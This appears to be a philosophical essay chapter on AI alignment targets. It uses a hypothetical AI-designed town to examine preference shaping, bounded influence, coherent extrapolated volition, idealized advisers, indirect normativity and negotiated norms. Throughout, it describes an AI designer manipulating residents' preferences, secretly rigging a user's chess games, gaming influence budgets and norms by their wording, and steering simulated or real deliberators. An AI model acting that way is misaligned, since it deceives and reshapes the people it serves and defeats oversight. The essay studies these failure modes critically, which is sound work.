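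Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that asking doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because a system could change the meta-preferences first. They regard these as more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily an AI could shift them. In the town, the designer could wait until Ines's new neighbours had made her embarrassed by her ambition and then ask whether she would mind losing it, and her consent would be sincere. The builders could reduce this risk by asking her before she arrived and requiring the designer to keep to those answers, but that would bring back lock-in.

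Tomas's neighbours and school shaped both what he likes and what he thinks he ought to like. Nobody could have asked for his consent when he was a baby, and the same is true of every baby. At twenty he can refuse changes he recognizes as unwelcome, which has some value, but he can't give informed consent to caring about music he has never heard.

### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences and that this is not bad in itself. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. Their AI would estimate a person's wellbeing and try to improve it, within limits on how it changes her. They present the idea as a sketch and report no experiments.

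One limit is reflective endorsement, by which they mean that the person, judging by her preferences at the end of the period, wouldn't regret how it went. This is weaker than informed and unhurried approval. Bob the believer wouldn't regret it, so by itself this limit has the same weakness as final reward. It is somewhat safer as a limit than as a target, because once people's regret is low enough, the AI gains nothing by making their approval stronger. But an AI that couldn't meet the limit by serving Ines well could still meet it by changing her preferences.

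Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, and restrict the gap between them in two ways:

sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ influence budget

gap at each step ≤ maximum gap.

Suppose Ines's interest in the viola would stay at 8 out of 10 without the designer. The builders set a maximum gap of 1 from that baseline and a total budget of 24 over 24 months. The designer can lower her interest to 7 in the first month and hold it there for the whole period, because 24 monthly gaps of 1 add up to 24. Kanwal and Tran describe the second restriction as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline, so the designer can use the whole allowance in one step.

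More importantly, if the builders start a new period after two years with a new baseline of 7, the designer can lower her interest to 6, and could bring it to 0 in sixteen years without ever breaking the rule. To prevent this, the builders would have to keep comparing her interest with what it would have been if she had never met the designer, which becomes harder to estimate every year.

Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. If the designer tossed a coin to decide whether to raise her interest to 10 or lower it to 6, the expected value would still be 8 and the gap would be zero. A measure that compared the full range of likely outcomes would detect the change.

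Tomas passes most of these tests no matter how the designer raised him. He doesn't regret his life. Whether the designer has exceeded its influence budget depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave for others to choose. They warn that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Under a separate limit, the AI may not make people's factual errors worse, but Tomas's ignorance of orchestras isn't getting worse.

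Their most promising idea for someone like Tomas is that an AI should preserve a person's future options, including her ability to develop new preferences, when it is unsure what she wants or when her wants conflict or keep changing. The AI can do this without knowing what an uninfluenced life would look like. If the designer followed this rule for Tomas, it would have to teach him to read difficult books and keep the road out of town open. But the rule wouldn't apply to him, because the designer has spent twenty years making his wants clear, consistent and stable, and would have little doubt about them. The rule would work better for him if it applied however confident the designer was.

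### Comparing Tomas with other people's children

Every child is influenced while growing up, and few people think that this alone makes the child's later preferences worthless. But one designer was behind all of Tomas's influences. Most children are influenced by parents, teachers and friends who have different aims and contradict each other, and none of these people controls everything the child sees.

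Kanwal and Tran point out that the right baseline for educational software may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. The town's builders could adapt this by comparing young people who grew up there with young people from several communities that the designer doesn't run. The comparison can't show what Tomas would otherwise have wanted, but it could show that the town has an unusual effect on its children. Suppose 60 percent of twenty-year-olds in the other communities want to live somewhere else for a while, but only 3 percent in the town do. The town may be a pleasant place to stay, or the designer may have raised people who don't wonder what else there is. To find out which, the builders would need help from people the designer didn't raise.

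## Designing for what people would want on reflection

Outsiders might notice that the town had narrowed Tomas's wishes, but they couldn't say what he would want if he knew what he was missing. Most evenings he plays chess at the café against simulated characters, and he nearly always wins because the designer makes them blunder whenever he is in trouble. He thinks he is a strong player and rates these evenings 10. If he knew about the blunders, had played a few people who were really trying to beat him, and had a month to think, he might ask for something different.

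A designer could try to work out what people would want on reflection and aim at that. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend this kind of target as a promising basis for a superintelligent AI's ethics because they think human values are too complex to specify easily. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

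### From one wish to humanity's

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an imaginary man, Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would choose B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what such an improved version of them would want.

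People barely notice when they correct one mistaken belief. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to go much further and work out what everyone alive would want under four improved conditions.

| Improved condition | What it changes for Tomas |
|---|---|
| He knew more | He would know that his opponents blunder on purpose |
| He thought faster | He would see now, instead of in ten years, how little these games teach him |
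| He were more the person he wishes he were | He wishes he minded losing less, so wishes that come from this fear would count for less |
| He had grown up farther together with other people | He would have argued about his life with others instead of deciding alone |

The third condition can remove a wish that contains no factual mistake. In another example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he wants to protect others from Steve. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

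Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Tomas would probably agree at once that he doesn't want fake victories, so the distance there is short. He might need years of education to see why he should take up composing. If he couldn't understand a wish at all, the distance would be long.

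### What happens when people disagree

The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. He gives no formula, but if each person in the larger group cared 1 unit and each person in the smaller group cared 8, the totals for every hundred people would be 60 and 80.

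Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If the AI's predictions of what people would want became too chaotic, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

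Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's later version of the idea, supposes that people all want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. An AI that followed this rule would design much less than the one in the town. Yudkowsky's own sketch of a good future has a small set of background rules that people can learn and use, and no AI that optimizes every detail of individual lives.

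Yampolskiy's personal version of CEV removes this restraint. In a universe built for Tomas alone, a mistaken prediction about him would shape everything around him, whereas in humanity's version it would have little effect unless predictions about many other people matched it.

Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish and rejected it as a starting point. He thought humanity could later choose such an arrangement, but if programmers began with it, nobody could revise the rules for how individuals affect each other. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's wishes might turn the baby into something other than a human adult, because the baby's mind may contain no wish to become one.

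In any version, programmers have to choose a method to start the process. Yudkowsky admits that this choice could have a huge effect, and that different reasonable methods might lead to different futures. He hoped the first method would only have to be good enough to find out which method people would prefer, and could then replace itself with that one. The programmers also have to decide whose wishes to include. An Arbital page defends counting everyone now alive because this is a simple boundary that includes everyone who could object to being left out. A commenter on the page replies that people could argue just as well for counting the dead or future generations, or for giving more weight to those who already have more influence.

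### Yudkowsky's later doubts

While preparing the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky decided that part of it was already out of date. He had mixed up a method for deciding what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live. He left the old text in, added a note, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a distant goal. According to Arbital, CEV is the ideal goal for a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident that they can make it pursue a very complicated target. But it is far too difficult for a first attempt, so the first advanced AI should perform a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger.

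In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of settling disagreements. In this method, people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, the expected value of choosing a dictator at random is

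0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 percent should be willing to give the would-be tormentors control of all resources to be spared. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a fallback, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt, even with plenty of time to deliberate.

### The fully informed adviser

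Philosophers had defined a person's good in a similar way long before. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which meant repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts at the right moments. Each time Tomas felt like going to the café, he would picture his opponent spotting the winning move and playing a different one. He might stop wanting to go, or he might still want to because he likes the company and enjoys an easy game as other people enjoy an easy crossword. If he still wanted to go, Brandt would count his desire as rational.

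In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. In an example from his *Moral Realism*, published the same year, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in his condition. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

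A fully informed Tomas would know so much about chess that no café game could interest him. On Railton's account, this boredom is irrelevant, because the informed Tomas is an adviser choosing for a twenty-year-old who hates losing and has never played an honest game. The adviser might recommend opponents only slightly better than Tomas, since ten defeats in a row could put him off chess for good, and might keep one easy evening a week. Railton's adviser could therefore recommend a change even if Tomas's present desire would pass Brandt's test.

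### Can one adviser understand every life?

The adviser's task is much harder when the choice is between whole lives. Tomas could be a chess player, a nurse, a sailor or a monk, and full information presumably includes what each life is like from the inside. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could gather this information and then judge it fairly. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, his memories of earlier ones would affect how he experienced later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life in which someone never learns what the rest of society offers. An adviser who remembered other lives couldn't experience that life as it really is.

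The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly recovered so many memories would be a good judge, or that this final viewpoint would deserve more trust than those of the people who had lived each life. Connie Rosati also argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what someone can appreciate depends partly on their personality, so an adviser who could appreciate every life might have little left in common with the person he was advising.

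The best reply is that most decisions need far less information. For example, predicting that Tomas would prefer honest games doesn't require living as a monk. This reply works for an AI that corrects a few mistakes in an existing life, but it gives much less support to a world designer that chooses whole lives for people, because the adviser would then need to compare those lives.

Sobel also suggested that a perfect adviser might see his actual self's condition as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. A reader on Arbital proposes giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then think of Tomas as misinformed and know ways to improve his life. This limit seems sensible, although an adviser who knows only what Tomas could learn is no longer fully informed.

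### The order of reflection

Even a competent adviser's answer may depend on how he reached it. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that someone could end up with very different values after learning the same things, depending on the order in which they read books or met people. Tomas might come to admire mastery and find a hospital ward tedious if he first spent a year at a chess academy, but he might find the academy vain if he spent the year on the ward first.

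Some experiences also change people's values so that they approve of the experience afterward. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows it would convert her has to decide whether reading it belongs in her reflection. She now considers it brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. In another example, people who try a bliss machine come to regard time in it as the highest good. A designer that counted a month in the machine as part of being fully informed could conclude that everyone, on reflection, wants the machine.

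Letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't solve the problem. Tomas may have no settled view about methods, or he may choose one that locks in his current opinions early. Asking which method he would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because someone must first define ideal reflection. His approval of the method afterward would be weak evidence that it was good. As Carlsmith points out, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

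One reply is that different ways of reflecting may lead to similar conclusions, or at least to conclusions with enough in common to be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and most of them might make better choices for him than he would make without further thought. Similarly, nearly every informed version of Tomas might reject secretly fixed games, even if they disagreed about careers. A designer could act on what they agree on and leave the choice of career to Tomas. But no one has shown how much agreement to expect, and it wouldn't be enough for a designer that needs a complete plan for his life.

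### Why listen to the idealized self?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If several people disagree about the time, it makes sense to trust the one with good eyesight and a reliable watch, because there is a correct time and she is more likely to know it. But if an idealized person's wishes are what make things valuable, there is no separate fact about value for that person to get right, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer those wishes to the actual person's.

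Defenders can answer that information helps people understand what they are choosing. Tomas wants to beat opponents who are trying to win, and he doesn't know that his aren't. Correcting his mistake respects a wish he already has. Carlsmith accepts this justification but thinks it covers too little, since most idealizers also want reflection to settle conflicts between people's wishes. Perhaps Tomas wants to win and also wants to be someone who doesn't care about winning. He can't work out which wish he should give up just by learning more facts. The case for idealizing is therefore strong for correcting factual mistakes but much weaker for remaking someone's character.

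A person's idealized self may also have values that seem strange to that person. Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says are something like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Either galaxy Joe sees something precious that the ordinary Joe can't, or he has become an alien whose wishes have no authority over the ordinary Joe. Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone settle which is true.

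To keep the adviser connected to the person he advises, Rosati suggested in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) that an improved condition counts only if the actual person, thinking clearly under ordinary circumstances, would care about what they would want in that condition. Tomas would probably care about what he would want if he had seen the café's records, but he might not care about what he would want if he were vastly more intelligent.

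Yudkowsky sets a similar limit for people. He says a friend should stop extrapolating Fred's wishes where Fred would no longer readily agree, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit to a superintelligent AI. He thinks an AI that granted a fatal wish after Fred had dismissed its warnings would be little better than a murderer. That is a good reason to let an AI refuse a disastrous request, but a much weaker reason to let it redesign Fred's evenings against his will.

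### Goodhart's law again

Even if philosophers settled all these disputes, the designer could only optimize a prediction of what Tomas would want on reflection, and that prediction is another proxy.

Suppose the designer studies a thousand people who left the town, saw more of the world and looked back on their lives. Most of them regretted their easy pleasures and were proud of what they had found difficult. The designer concludes that people approve of difficulty on reflection, which may be true within the range of lives in its data. It then searches for the evening with the highest predicted approval and chooses one in which Tomas plays grandmasters in an unheated room and loses every game. Here extremal Goodhart produces pointless hardship instead of empty comfort.

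His misery would at least have lowered the designer's score under the nightly rating. With the new target, the designer can discount his 2 out of 10 as the opinion of someone who doesn't know enough. Idealized preferences are a better target in principle, because they exclude satisfaction that depends on deception. But a designer that pursues them can dismiss the complaints that would have revealed its mistakes.

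Predictions of what people would want on reflection are harder to check than other proxies. Video platforms can compare their predicted survey answers with real ones, but nobody can survey a fully informed version of a person.

The builders can test some short-distance predictions. They could have someone independent tell Tomas about the blunders and see whether he asks for honest games, as the designer predicted. The designer shouldn't tell him itself, because it could choose words that made its prediction come true. Even if the designer were right in 95 of 100 such tests, this would give the builders little evidence about whether he should become a composer.

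The builders also can't reliably judge the predicted ideal world by whether they like it. Yudkowsky expects any future that has made moral progress to contain something that horrifies us, just as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. Arbital suggests that if ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have looked at the result and rejected it because too few people died gloriously in battle. But if they had refused to look, they might have missed a fatal error. Yudkowsky considered appointing a single "Last Judge", who would see the result and could only approve it or stop it. This gives the programmers less opportunity to impose their own tastes, but the judge could still stop real progress or approve a disaster.

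### A simulated mind sets the target

Paul Christiano tried to state the target precisely enough for an AI to pursue. Nick Bostrom had used the term indirect normativity for giving an AI its values by describing a way of arriving at them instead of listing them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a definition, which works roughly as follows:

1. Take detailed brain data from a real person and mathematically define a model of the mind that would explain them.
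2. Define an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and place the modelled person in it.
3. Let them think for as long as they need, with copies of themselves or other simulated people to help.
4. At the end, they produce a number, using any calculation they like. The AI in the real world acts to make this number as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would produce, without running it. If the AI could work out that the modelled person would eventually define the number so that torture lowered it, the AI would have a reason not to torture anyone.

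Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, readers described several ways the reflection could go wrong. Someone shut in a box to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by creating a pleasant environment and some company. But one reader imagined that a person with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the question forever. Early choices about surroundings could also affect every later choice, so a slightly different start might produce a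 very different answer.

A community of simulated thinkers could also drift away from the values it started with. If it has a 1 percent chance each year of going wrong without noticing, its chance of staying on course for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The thinkers could watch each other for drift, but if they all began as copies of one person, they might share the same blind spots. And if they searched widely for the ideal world, they might fall for one of Armstrong's siren worlds.

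The AI outside the simulation could also influence the result. If the thinkers try to predict how it will respond to their answer, its likely behaviour becomes part of their reasoning, and it may be able to steer them towards a number that is easy to raise. One participant proposed that the simulation take no input from the AI and that the thinkers avoid simulating it, at least until they know how to do so safely. This would block the most direct form of influence, but it relies on the thinkers being as careful as their designers hoped.

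Even if the reflection went perfectly, the AI might fail to predict its outcome. A reader illustrated this by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data that can't feasibly be reversed. The definition would still identify the same person and the same conclusions, but the AI couldn't deduce from it that torture is bad, because it couldn't recover the data. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as we are would realize what the definition was for and learn about people by watching or asking them. Its predictions would then depend heavily on what it saw and whom it asked.

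### Giving people time to think

A more modest approach is to give real people better conditions for making decisions. Even a delay can change what they choose. *Mixing Virtue and Vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) found that people picked more undemanding films to watch immediately than to watch on later days. If Tomas had to book his opponents a week ahead, he might choose stronger ones. A choice made in advance isn't necessarily wiser, since people also plan worthy activities that they won't enjoy.

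Discussion and information can have larger effects. In 2019, researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports that, compared with a control group, participants' policy views moved closer together and their hostility towards the other party fell substantially. The study shows that people can change their minds under better conditions, but it has no independent standard for judging whether the new views are better.

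Deliberation asks real people, so it avoids having to predict what an imaginary adviser would think. But the participants lack full information, and the process is too slow for most of the thousands of small choices a world designer makes. The organizer also has great influence, because they choose the topics, briefing material and experts. For example, if the designer organized a weekend on the future of the café, it could steer the outcome by inviting three experts on the benefits of winning.

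### Collecting values instead of votes

*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, proposes a method that asks for more reflection than a quick preference but less than a weekend of deliberation. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation. It tries to get past slogans and find out what the person would pay attention to when making a good choice, then summarizes this on a card. Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. Their answers form a network called a moral graph, in which values rank higher when people judge them wiser than others for that situation.

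For Tomas's chess, one card might describe enjoying the confidence that comes from winning, and another might describe learning from a strong opponent. If many people judged that moving from the first to the second made someone wiser, the designer would have a reason to offer harder games.

The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how to advise someone about an abortion. About 89 percent felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose in the graph even though nobody had labeled these people experts.

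These results are encouraging, particularly on such divisive topics. But they are mainly another satisfaction score, this time for the process, and they don't show that anyone who followed the resulting advice lived better. The graph also records what participants generally consider wiser rather than each person's own final verdict, and Tomas may be an exception. The researchers decided what counts as a value and how the chatbot would ask about it, so they set many of the conditions under which people reflected.

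If an AI used such a graph to design a world and then consulted the residents again, its design could influence their answers. Children raised among people who admired easy contentment would probably judge it wise.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and others, extends this approach from AI systems to institutions such as markets and governments. It argues that both simple preferences and loosely worded statements of values leave out too much of what people care about, and calls for richer models of values and norms. It is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show that the approach works at that scale.

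### Agreed norms

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor target even in idealized form, because they don't capture the full meaning of people's values and because those values can conflict in ways that no single ranking represents. They propose that an AI instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. We judge doctors and teachers partly by such norms. A chess teacher, for example, shouldn't let a pupil believe he is winning honest games when he isn't, even if the pupil's idealized self would approve.

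The town could adopt a norm that the designer must not secretly rig games. An inspector could check compliance from the café's records without knowing how satisfied Tomas is or what he would want after a century of thought. People who disagree about whether winning matters could still accept the norm. The norm also doesn't require the designer to find the best possible life for him, which reduces the pressure to search for strange worlds that score well.

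Relying on negotiated norms makes the goal less ambitious. An AI designer could obey every norm and still provide a dull town, much as a teacher can follow every rule without inspiring anyone. It could also follow the wording of a norm but defeat its purpose, for example by disclosing the fixed games on page 40 of a notice that nobody reads. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical case and don't report a trial in which an AI governed by negotiated norms served people better than one governed by their preferences.

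Negotiation also brings back the question of who sets the conditions, including who takes part, what they know, how long they have and what happens if they can't agree. In the town, the designer raised many of the residents who would negotiate. Tomas might see nothing wrong with fixed games if every game he had ever played was fixed. The builders could invite outsiders to the talks, but outsiders might ban things that residents have good reasons to enjoy. For fixed games, the negotiators could agree to require disclosure and leave the rest to Tomas. If he knew which opponents were trying to win, he could play honest games on most nights and an easy one on Fridays.
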